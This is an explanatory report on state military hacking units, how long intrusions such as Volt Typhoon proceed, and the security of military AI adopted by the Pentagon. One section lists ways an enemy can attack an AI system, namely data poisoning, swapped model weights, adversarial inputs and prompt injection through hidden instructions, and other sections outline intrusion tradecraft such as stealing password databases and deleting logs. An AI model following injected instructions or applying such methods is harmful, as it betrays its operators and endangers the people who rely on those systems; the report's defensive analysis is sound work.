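# Military hacking units, information warfare and the security of military AI

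## How hacking became a military profession and what military AI adds to defend

In military hacking, armed forces and intelligence services use computer intrusion to spy on other states, sabotage their equipment and prepare for war. An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, and it lasts from the first entry until the intruder is gone. In the 1980s individuals carried out most intrusions, and a few of them sold what they found. By 2010 the United States had a military command for hacking, and other states were building their own units.

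Armed forces have since adopted machine-learning systems, known together as military AI, for targeting, sensing, command, logistics, analysis and autonomous vehicles. These systems run on ordinary computers and networks and have all the same weaknesses. They also have some that older software lacked, because they learn their behaviour from data that an enemy can sometimes access.

### Basic terms

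A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or settings that lets someone do what the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw to gain access. When a maker learns of a flaw, it normally issues a patch, and from then on the flaw mainly endangers owners who have not installed the patch. In armed forces that can be a large group, since a ship at sea or a radar on watch cannot restart whenever a patch comes out. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists; the name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. Many intrusions need no exploit, such as when an intruder logs in with a stolen password.

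Spying and sabotage differ in what an intruder does once inside a system. A spy copies files and leaves everything working, while a saboteur alters or deletes data or disables systems. States routinely spy on each other in peacetime, but wrecking another state's military equipment can count as a use of force. Both jobs need the same way in and the same accounts, and an intruder who can read a file can often change it. So a defender who finds foreign intruders in a logistics system usually cannot tell whether they wanted the shipping lists or the means to scramble them in a crisis.

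Security engineers sort the damage by what the owner loses:

- Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the information. Insurgents in Iraq broke it when they recorded live video from US drones with cheap commercial software, as US officials acknowledged in 2009. The radio link carried the video unencrypted.
- Integrity means that data and programs stay as their owner left them. Suppose an intruder shifts the coordinates of a hospital on a list of places that aircraft must not strike. Every computer goes on working, and the aircrew fly with a wrong map.
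- Availability means that the system works when someone needs it. In January 2009 a self-spreading program named Conficker got into the French navy's network, and by press accounts some Rafale fighters stayed on the ground because their crews could not download flight plans. Nobody seems to have aimed it at France.

Crews notice a dead system within minutes. They may never notice a wrong one, which is why integrity matters so much for military AI.

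### From Hanover to Cyber Command

In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computer time. He found that someone was using the laboratory's machines without paying, and was trying to get from them into military computers across the United States, searching for words such as "nuclear" and "SDI", the missile-defence programme of the time. The intruder relied on simple methods, guessing passwords, using default accounts that nobody had closed, and exploiting a flaw in the mail component of a popular text editor. After watching for months, Stoll planted invented SDI files that were long enough to keep the intruder connected while telephone engineers traced the call to Markus Hess in Hanover. Hess belonged to a small group of West German hackers who sold what they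 found to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, but were not employed by it. A West German court convicted three of them in 1990 and gave them suspended sentences.

Moonlight Maze, an FBI investigation that began in 1998, found that intruders had spent about two years inside networks at the Pentagon, NASA, the Department of Energy and several universities, and had copied a very large amount of unclassified but sensitive research. Investigators traced connections to Russia and noticed that the intruders kept Moscow office hours and took Russian Orthodox holidays off, which suggests organised, salaried work. The Russian government denied involvement, and no court ever tested the evidence.

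The Pentagon keeps its classified networks apart from the internet, and neither of these campaigns is known to have reached them. That separation failed in 2008, when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The program on the drive copied itself onto unclassified and classified systems of US Central Command, the headquarters for the region. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the episode in 2010. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency without naming the state (later reporting pointed to Russia) and called the breach the most significant of US military computers to date. The program was designed to send material to servers under foreign control, but it could send nothing from a network without an internet connection until somebody carried a drive back out. Public sources do not establish whether anything valuable left.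 The clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took more than a year, and the Pentagon banned flash drives for part of that time.

On June 23, 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). The command absorbed a task force that defended military networks and a component that planned attacks on other people's networks. The Defense Department declared cyberspace an operational domain the same year, and its 2010 defence review ranked it with land, sea, air and space. The command began operating in 2010. Its commander also directs the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, which lent it staff and equipment at the start. By 2018 the command's force had 133 teams and around 6,200 people. Unlike the ring around Hess, which ended with a few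 arrests, a command can continue an operation when people leave, because it recruits and trains their replacements.

### The parts of a military AI system

Making and using a program that marks vehicles in drone video, for example, involves six parts, and an enemy can interfere with each one.

1. Data collection. People gather a great many images and label the vehicles in them. An enemy who knows where the images come from can stage what the camera records, or slip false examples into a collection that the developers download. An enemy who merely reads the collection learns what the other side is looking for.
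2. Training. A computer adjusts the numbers inside the model, over and over, until its answers match the labels. False examples do their harm at this stage, by teaching the model a wrong lesson; the practice is called data poisoning. Training also relies on software from many outside suppliers, and a supply-chain attack, which tampers with something the target takes from others, can reach the model through them.
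3. The stored model. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Whoever copies the file has the model. Whoever swaps it for another changes the behaviour of every machine that later loads it.
4. The computers and the cloud. The model runs on servers that administrators manage through a control plane, the layer of a cloud platform from which they can reach every application on it. An intruder with an administrator's rights can read, alter or switch off the lot.
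5. Sensors and links. In the field the camera sends its pictures over a radio link, which an enemy can jam or imitate. The enemy can also leave the electronics alone and change the scene, with decoys or with markings that make the model misread what it sees (an adversarial input). A language model reads text, and there the equivalent is prompt injection: instructions hidden in a document, which the model then follows.
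6. The operator. A person looks at the marked vehicles and decides what to do. False alarms can teach that person to ignore the system, and a long run of correct answers can teach the same person to stop checking it. Working on an enemy's judgement in this way belongs to information warfare, which combines hacking with jamming, deception and propaganda.

Armed forces had to guard servers, accounts and radio links long before they used AI models. The training data and the scene in front of the sensor are newer concerns, and an enemy can tamper with either without breaking into a military network. A model's weights are stored in a file, which is easy to protect from tampering, at least in principle. The maker computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, and anyone who receives the file can compute the fingerprint again and compare. This check detects changes made after training but not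 problems introduced during training, because a badly trained model also has a valid fingerprint. Nobody can yet find such problems by reading billions of weights the way an engineer reads source code.

Writers on the security of military AI tend to start with the worst outcomes. Paganini (2026), in *AI, Cyberwarfare, and Autonomous Weapons*, lists false sensor data, manipulated targeting, degraded drone communications and hijacked weapons, but cites no case of any of them. His discussion of interfaces is better supported. The US Army's "Right to Integrate" initiative asks the makers of missiles, drones, radars and sensors to open their software interfaces so that AI agents (programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks) can connect the systems in real time. Ukraine's forces did something similar, which let them quickly link drones, sensors and fire control. Each open interface also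 gives attackers another place to try to break in.

### How far adoption has gone

The US military's use of AI rose steeply in 2026. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff commercial language models for office work. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. By September 22, he said, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

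The total number of users is slightly uncertain. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher number, which a senior official gave within two days of Mazol's talk, but the users in one week cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the system. Mazol may have repeated an old count, since *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported 1.7 million three weeks earlier, or the two officials may have counted different things. On either figure, more than half the workforce has tried it.

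Many people have tried GenAI.mil, but they don't necessarily rely on it. A press release from the War Department (a name the administration now uses alongside Department of Defense), *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, reported that the portal had 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in its first five months, or roughly 15 to 75 prompts per user. It also reported hundreds of thousands of agents. But in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the models to an inbox, and that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The two accounts of agents may differ because access varies between offices.

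Palantir's Maven Smart System is much closer to combat. It combines intelligence and sensor data for commanders and helps them choose targets faster. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign, or about 340 a day. He did not say how many targets the military would have struck without Maven, so we can't tell from this figure how much Maven contributed.

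Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, by Stanley's count, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Replacing older systems leaves defenders with fewer to patch and watch, but an intruder who gets into Maven may find in it what used to be spread over several.

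Commercial firms supply most of the models. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic in the summer of 2025. Eight companies signed agreements for classified networks on May 1, 2026, a date given in the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Four of them run large clouds (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle). The others are the chipmaker NVIDIA and the model developers OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31. Mazol said that the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its special access programmes, which restrict information even more tightly.

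Anthropic is missing from the May list because of a dispute over contract terms. The company wanted to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated the firm a supply-chain risk. The concern was closer to availability than to sabotage through a supplier, which the phrase usually suggests. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that the model's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. In a parallel case, a district judge had found in August that the government had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and that ruling still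 stands.

The dispute also showed how few suppliers the Pentagon had relied on. Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of the migration, told reporters on September 10 that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other vendors. He said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". Having several suppliers protects against losing one, but it also gives an enemy more companies whose staff, software and networks it can target.

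The department is also short of computing power. It cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, Mazol said, and it is asking Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme for data centres that the government would own and contractors would run. It also wants computing power in its priority theatres and in containers at the front for the troops. A model running in one of those containers needs its weights there too, so an enemy might obtain them by capturing the hardware instead of hacking.

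## What professional hacking units have that other attackers lack

Markus Hess got into American military computers mostly by simple methods such as guessing passwords, which still work. Professional hacking units, the standing military and intelligence organisations whose job is to break into foreign computer systems, use simple methods whenever they can. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, written for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked security experts which attackers could carry out which attacks on AI developers. The experts rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. A state's extra resources matter most against a target that has closed the easy ways in, as a classified network or a careful AI company should have.

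### What a standing organisation adds

A professional unit can divide the work among its members. In July 2018 US prosecutors charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with breaking into the Democratic Party's networks in 2016. The prosecutors said that some officers of Unit 26165 developed the malware while others researched targets and sent the deceptive emails, and that officers of Unit 74455 helped to publish the stolen material. No court has tested the charges, because the officers live in Russia.

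Military hacking units can draw on expertise from the rest of the armed forces. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of US Cyber Command, said at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in January 2026 that he relies on the Air Force's knowledge of air-defence networks when he plans an operation against one (*To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan*, 2026). Criminals also specialise, and they buy malware and stolen passwords from one another, but they would have trouble hiring someone who knows how an enemy's air defences behave.

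Salaried staff can also keep access to a network for years without making money from it. US agencies reported in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had kept its access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. A criminal would normally have sold the access or demanded a ransom much sooner.

Some staff in these units work only on finding zero-days and turning them into exploits that every team in the organisation can use. A government can also help its units by law. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. *Sleight of Hand* (Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, 2023) traces how these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, which may learn of some flaws before a patch exists.

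States can reach the cables and exchanges that carry other people's traffic. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe how GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, hacked the Belgian telephone company Belgacom. The agency picked out individual engineers and diverted their web browsing to imitation pages that infected their computers. A criminal can build an imitation page, but usually has to persuade the victim to visit it.

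A professional unit can send officers to a target it cannot reach remotely. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four GRU men beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for attacking its wireless network in the boot of their hired car. The men carried diplomatic passports, so the Netherlands sent them home, whereas Hess had faced a trial. States can also recruit a target's employees. Of the threats to AI companies' know-how, human spying most worried the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted.

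Professional units also take more trouble to stay hidden, at least in theory. They often live off the land, which means working inside a network with its own legitimate tools and accounts, and they route their traffic through other people's equipment. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation that infected 200,000 devices worldwide, including home and small-office routers. Traffic sent through such a router looks like an ordinary customer's. Discipline varies a good deal, though. One of the men in The Hague had kept a taxi receipt showing that his ride to a Moscow airport began on a street beside a GRU barracks.

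### China's Cyberspace Force

On April 19, 2024, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, hacking and information-warfare troops since the end of 2015. Its three successors now report directly to the Central Military Commission, the highest body in the Chinese armed forces. One is the Cyberspace Force. Costello (2025) worked out its structure in *The Cyberspace Force* from thousands of recruitment notices, purchasing documents, academic papers and news reports.

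Five regional Technical Reconnaissance Bases, in Nanjing, Guangzhou, Chengdu, Shenyang and Beijing, collect and analyse intelligence. Each roughly matches one of the military's theatre commands. The bases absorbed listening and hacking units from the navy, the air force, the general staff and the old military regions. They support the theatre commanders but answer to the Cyberspace Force. Costello suspects a political motive, since a general who depends on the leadership in Beijing for his intelligence is less able to become a rival centre of power.

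The Cyberspace Operations Base, also in Beijing, is in charge of attacks for the whole country. It combines hackers with psychological-warfare and electronic-warfare troops, some of the latter tracking and jamming satellites. Its research units find flaws, break encryption and work out how to get past security software. One of these units comes from the institute in Wuxi that developed the Sunway chips for a record-breaking Chinese supercomputer.

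According to Costello, PLA hackers had a reputation before the reforms for "smash and grab" raids, moonlighting and stealing company secrets. The general staff's departments, the services and the military regions each searched for vulnerabilities, wrote tools and obtained servers separately. Since the reforms, the hackers have focused on intelligence targets and on preparing attacks for the start of a war, and their technique has improved. Costello thinks centralisation is a likely cause. A single headquarters can forbid moonlighting and share a good exploit with every team, so they don't have to duplicate the research.

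The second half of that argument is easier to accept than the first. Other events in those years would have made the PLA more careful however it was organised. The security company Mandiant published the location of a PLA hacking unit in Shanghai in 2013, US prosecutors charged five of its officers in 2014, and in September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Recruitment notices and tenders are also better evidence of where units sit than of how their operators behave. A unit with its own researchers does not always use sophisticated methods. Costello places part of a PLA research institute inside the Operations Base, and US prosecutors have charged four of that institute's members with stealing the personal records of about 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The intruders used a flaw for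 which a patch had been available for two months.

The Strategic Support Force, the first attempt at centralising, didn't last long either. *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives several possible reasons. Its leaders may have been corrupt, its space, hacking and information troops may never have worked together properly, or the PLA may have meant it as a temporary home until each part could operate on its own.

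### Contractors and militias

Chinese hackers also work outside the PLA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PLA Strategy Now Openly Touts Cyber Forces* reported on the first authoritative PLA text to describe the country's network-warfare forces openly. The text divides them into military units, civilian agencies that work with the military's authorisation, and outside groups that the state can mobilise.

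In February 2024 somebody posted several hundred internal files of i-Soon, a hacking contractor based in Shanghai, on GitHub. They included product manuals, contracts, samples of stolen data and chats in which employees complained about their pay. The police and the Ministry of State Security were its main customers, and the files also mention the PLA. According to a US indictment unsealed in March 2025, i-Soon charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes it worked to order, and sometimes it broke in first and then looked for a buyer, much as the Hanover hackers did with the KGB. So even if Costello is right about the army, there is still a market for hacking in the rest of the Chinese system. Contractors can also do serious work. The Department of War attributes Salt Typhoon, an espionage campaign inside several US telephone companies, to a Chinese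 cybersecurity firm.

The cyber militias are reserve units of civilians who keep their jobs at universities, state companies and security firms and serve under the joint leadership of local government and the PLA. *Mobilizing Cyber Power* (Green, 2025) examined 136 of these units. The militias have existed since the late 1990s, but for years they had vague orders and little common training. Since 2018 the state has set stricter recruitment quotas, scheduled more regular exercises with the PLA, and offered tax breaks and procurement preference to firms that join. The security company Antiy runs the largest unit, and its competitor Qihoo 360 also has one.

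Most of the militias' work is defensive, such as protecting infrastructure and logistics networks, which frees the PLA's best operators for harder jobs. Green argues that the militias could also join attacks in a war over Taiwan, and would need less preparation than ordinary reservists because many members already do similar work for a living. That is plausible for an Antiy engineer but less so for a member of a neglected university unit. Green calls the findings a snapshot that involves some extrapolation, since local offices form and disband these units with little notice.

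### The United States, Russia and North Korea

Cyber Command's Cyber Mission Force has about 6,200 people in 133 teams, not counting the National Security Agency's (NSA) own hackers. Many of the force's members never carry out attacks. The Congressional Research Service describes four kinds of team: national mission teams watch and block foreign hackers, combat mission teams carry out operations for regional commanders, protection teams guard the military's own networks, and support teams supply analysis and planning. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, of which $4.1 billion would go to Cyber Command and the rest to other defence bodies, including the NSA.

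CSIS repeats US estimates that China's former Strategic Support Force had 200,000 to 250,000 people, but that total included satellite and communications troops. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives a still looser figure of more than 175,000 Chinese hackers, inferred from a remark by Christopher Wray when he was FBI director. Wray said that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to one, but he didn't say whom he counted as a hacker. None of these numbers is a sound basis for comparing the size of the American and Chinese forces.

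Russia publishes no figures for the GRU's units, and most of what outsiders know comes from indictments and government warnings. Unit 26165 mainly spies. Unit 74455, which security companies call Sandworm, specialises in sabotage, and US prosecutors have charged its officers with cutting off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Unit 29155 was known for poisonings and explosions before it took up hacking. In September 2024 the United States and its allies blamed it for destructive malware that struck Ukrainian organisations in January 2022. Military hackers are not always skilled. The FBI judged Unit 29155's hackers to be junior officers who were learning on the job and got help from known criminals.

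North Korea's hackers work mostly for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its military intelligence service. A 2020 US Army manual put their main organisation at more than 6,000 people, many of them abroad. RAND cites a claim that hacking takes 10 to 20 per cent of the country's military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, nearly twice the upper estimate of what the state spends on them. They also steal weapons designs, and in 2024 US prosecutors described a group that funded its espionage by extorting ransoms from American hospitals.

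### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND classifies single operations because a national total provides so little information. Its scale of operational capacity runs from OC1 to OC5, and each level sets a rough ceiling on the people, time and money that go into one operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the scale in full.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
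| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Large criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
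| OC5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND also assumes that OC4 and OC5 attackers have legal cover and can intercept communications, and that OC5 attackers have infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. It puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal groups because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ. RAND pairs the scale with five security levels for defenders, SL1 to SL5.

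According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each operation were as large as OC4 allows, 100 of them would take 10,000 people and $1 billion. That is more people than the whole Cyber Mission Force has, so either the NSA and other agencies supply the rest or most of the operations are much smaller. The Washington Post reported that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, which makes RAND's order of magnitude believable, although outsiders can't tell how many of those operations reached OC4. A single OC5 operation would need about a sixth of the Cyber Mission Force for years.

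The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the original study agreed much more about what the lower levels could do than about OC4 and OC5. They differed particularly over whether attackers have zero-days "at scale", meaning a stockpile rather than one found for a particular attack. Many of the national-security experts said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, published cases make states look less capable than they are, and outsiders cannot check the top of the scale because it relies on the word of people with access to secrets.

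### The cost of one more target

RAND argues that the strength of a defence against a state depends on the marginal cost of an attack, meaning the extra cost of attacking one more target, because the state has usually already paid for exploits, tools and servers that it keeps ready for many operations. Security engineers often use the full price of defeating the defence instead. In RAND's example, they might conclude that a target worth less than $500,000 is fairly safe because an exploit for Google's Chrome browser costs that much to buy or develop, but a state may already have the exploit.

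In an illustration with invented running costs, a unit spends $500,000 on an exploit and another $20,000 on staff time and servers for each use.

- If the unit attacks one target, that target costs $520,000.
- If it attacks 50 targets, it spends $1.5 million in all, or $30,000 per target.
- A fifty-first target would cost only the extra $20,000.

The saving depends on secrecy, because once a victim notices the exploit and the software's maker issues a patch, owners who install the patch are safe. If each use of a $500,000 exploit carries a 2 per cent chance of discovery, the exploit lasts for 50 uses on average, at $10,000 each. A careless unit with a 10 per cent chance of discovery gets only ten uses on average, at $50,000 each. Staying hidden therefore makes a unit's attacks cheaper as well as harder to trace. This also matters for military AI, because the suppliers, the clouds and the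 armed forces use much of the same commercial software, and an exploit bought for one of them may work on the others.

A zero-day exploit can take only weeks to write, and the flaw it uses can stay secret for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. On average a flaw stayed out of public knowledge for 6.9 years after its first discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection. Writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

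In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android, and estimated that two or more people independently found 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year, a much faster rate than Ablon and Bogart found. They drew on reported flaws in software that many people search, while Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that one skilled group had chosen to keep. A state's stock is probably more like the group's collection. Both studies predate the AI models that now search code for flaws, so a zero-day may not last as long today.

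A unit can also lose many of its secrets at once. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that researchers and former employees traced to the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware, which the US and British governments attribute to North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June the GRU's Unit 74455 used the exploit in NotPetya, destructive malware aimed at Ukraine that did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by a White House estimate.

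Other attackers can also obtain a tool without a leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had started using versions of some of the same NSA tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group had most likely seen the tools in an attack on its own side and copied them. Every use of an exploit exposes it to someone who may learn from it, and over time some of a leading state's advantage passes to weaker attackers who never paid for the research.

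### Why many units fall short

Max Smeets argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that most states find it very hard to set up a hacking unit. Dozens have announced military cyber commands, but few are known to have carried out an operation that disrupted or destroyed anything. A working force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisation to hold them together. Smeets considers people the most important, and he means analysts, linguists, lawyers and system administrators as much as hackers. A government can buy an exploit within weeks, but without these people it will not know where to use it or what to do once it has access. His argument is consistent with RAND's. High fixed costs and a low cost per target favour the few states that have been investing for decades.

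Even the United States has trouble finding and training enough skilled operators. Operators in the Cyber Mission Force advance from basic to journeyman to master, and Hartman told the senators that the force had not produced many masters because training and certification took too long. Brigadier General Ryan Messer of the Joint Staff said that because of the force's size, commanders had to prioritize some efforts and accept risk in others. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand pointed out that the people the military wants may be earning $400,000 or $600,000 elsewhere. Officials defending a reform have a reason to emphasize problems, but Congress has heard the same complaints for years.

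The Pentagon's remedy is CYBERCOM 2.0, a plan with 97 tasks. The Army, Navy and other services would still recruit hackers and give them basic training. Cyber Command would get more say over their careers, standard extra pay, and three new organisations for managing talent, advanced training and new technology. Recruits would take an aptitude test, and good operators could stay in the work for more than one tour.

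Critics want a separate Cyber Force that would recruit and train its own people, as the Space Force does. Lonergan and Montgomery (2026), in *Implementing Cybercom 2.0 Should Not Postpone Establishing a Cyber Force*, argue that no plan like CYBERCOM 2.0 can make the existing services care about hacking. They quote a congressman's complaint that only one of about 13 generals and admirals at Cyber Command, a one-star general, had a background in the field. They also point out that Cyber Command's defenders have asked for more time at every stage, first to bring the teams to full strength, then to use new powers over a budget of about $2 billion, and now to carry out CYBERCOM 2.0. The defenders say a new service would take too long to set up when China wants to be ready for a war over Taiwan by 2027, but the plan's own training centre will not be fully running until 2031.

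That last point is strong, but it only shows that neither option would be ready by 2027. Hartman's better argument is that hackers who leave the Air Force for a separate service may lose touch with the people who understand air defences. CSIS draws a similar warning from China, where putting the troops into one force did not by itself make them work together. A Cyber Force could also cost up to $11 billion to set up and $20 billion a year to run, according to estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service, compared with the $7.7 billion now requested for all cyberspace operations.

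In June 2026, a commission convened by two think tanks, CSIS and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), proposed a Cyber Force of about 20,000 active-duty troops, with 6,000 civilians and a Cyber National Guard. The proposal is better evidence on how to build a Cyber Force than on whether to have one, because the commission deliberately did not address the second question (FDD, *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation*, 2026). Nine days after the report came out, Novelly (*Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*, 2026) reported that Gillibrand's amendment to create the service within the Department of the Army had failed in committee.

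## How an intrusion into a military network runs, and where it falls short in war

Professional hackers go through much the same steps in a long intrusion, whichever service or contractor employs them. Before they steal or break anything, they study the target, get in, make sure they can come back, gain wider access rights, move towards the systems they want and hide their traces.

The fullest public example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI responded to several of its intrusions and published their findings in February 2024 in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The victims mainly ran communications, energy, transport and water systems, some of them on Guam, where the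 United States has major bases. Military networks are usually better defended, but an intruder needs the same things from them.

### The steps of a long intrusion

Volt Typhoon's hackers start by studying the target from outside to learn the network's layout, its security products and the names of the people who run it. They find much of this through web searches and commercial services that index machines connected to the internet, though a classified network is much harder to study from outside. The hackers also learn when the staff normally work, and in some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords at night, when a login could set off an alarm. Owners can publish less about their staff and disconnect machines that don't need to be on the internet, but they can't prevent reconnaissance altogether.

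The group usually gets in by attacking a device at the edge of the network, such as a firewall, a router or the gateway through which employees log in from home. It often uses an old flaw for which anybody can download an exploit. In one case the intruders probably came through an unpatched firewall and found an administrator's account stored on it. Prompt patching would have stopped them there. Patching does not stop zero-days, which Volt Typhoon can also find and use, or supply-chain attacks such as the one through the software company SolarWinds in 2020, in which customers installed the tampered update themselves. To reach a network with no internet connection, an intruder needs a carrier, such as the flash drive in the 2008 breach of Central Command.

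An exploit that works today may fail after the next patch, so intruders look for a way back that doesn't depend on it. Many groups install a hidden program. Volt Typhoon prefers to log in to real accounts with stolen passwords, using the victim's own remote-access service as an employee would. Because people change their passwords, the hackers return for new ones. At one victim they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. A stolen password is much less useful if the login also requires a physical security key. A network owner who discovers the intruders can replace every password at once, but has to close the intruders' other ways in at the same time.

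Most accounts give access to very little, so intruders want an administrator's. They may get one by exploiting a flaw in the operating system or finding a password left in a file. In a typical office network, a few central servers hold a database of all users' names and scrambled passwords. Volt Typhoon copies that database and works out the passwords on its own computers, where the victim cannot see the attempts or lock an account after too many wrong guesses. Long passwords make this much slower. Network owners can also grant administrator's rights only while somebody needs them.

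With these accounts the hackers move from machine to machine. Volt Typhoon's hackers have looked for the equipment that runs physical processes and tried the manufacturers' default passwords on it. At one victim they had reached one control system and were in a position to reach another. The main obstacle is network separation, which leaves a computer in the pay office with no route to a pump or a radar. Armed forces have good reasons to weaken that separation, since commanders want sensors, logistics and weapons to share data, but an intruder can use the same connections.

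Intruders try to hide at every step. Volt Typhoon uses tools already present on the network ("living off the land"), deletes selected log entries and routes its traffic through other people's home and office routers. The network's owner can counter the deletions by sending a copy of each log entry straight to a separate store that the intruder can't alter, but somebody still has to read the entries and recognise the strange ones.

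An intruder who wants to steal files then needs only a way to copy them out of the network without being detected. Sabotage requires knowing what the target machine will do when its settings change, and learning that can take far longer than getting in.

### The breach of Cloud One

In November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Air Force began the platform in 2017. It runs applications for pay, personnel, maintenance and logistics on clouds from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. One application tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. In an Air Force press article, *Cloud One expands in midst of Great Power Competition*, Jennifer Parks reported that the platform had added its 150th application and could host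 anything classified secret or below.

One of the applications, Cloud-Based Command and Control, helps defend North American airspace. It shows radar feeds on a single interface and can take in more than 750 of them, according to The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month*. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among the system's components. DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024) reported that all of NORAD's air defence sectors had the system by September 2024.

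Testing had not kept up with delivery. In the same fiscal year, Air Force testers postponed assessing the application under operational conditions because the software was immature. The Pentagon's test office approved the overall test plan on condition that the Air Force supply a better strategy for cyber tests, with a schedule (according to DOT&E's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*). The office planned to report in a classified document how well the application would survive a cyberattack.

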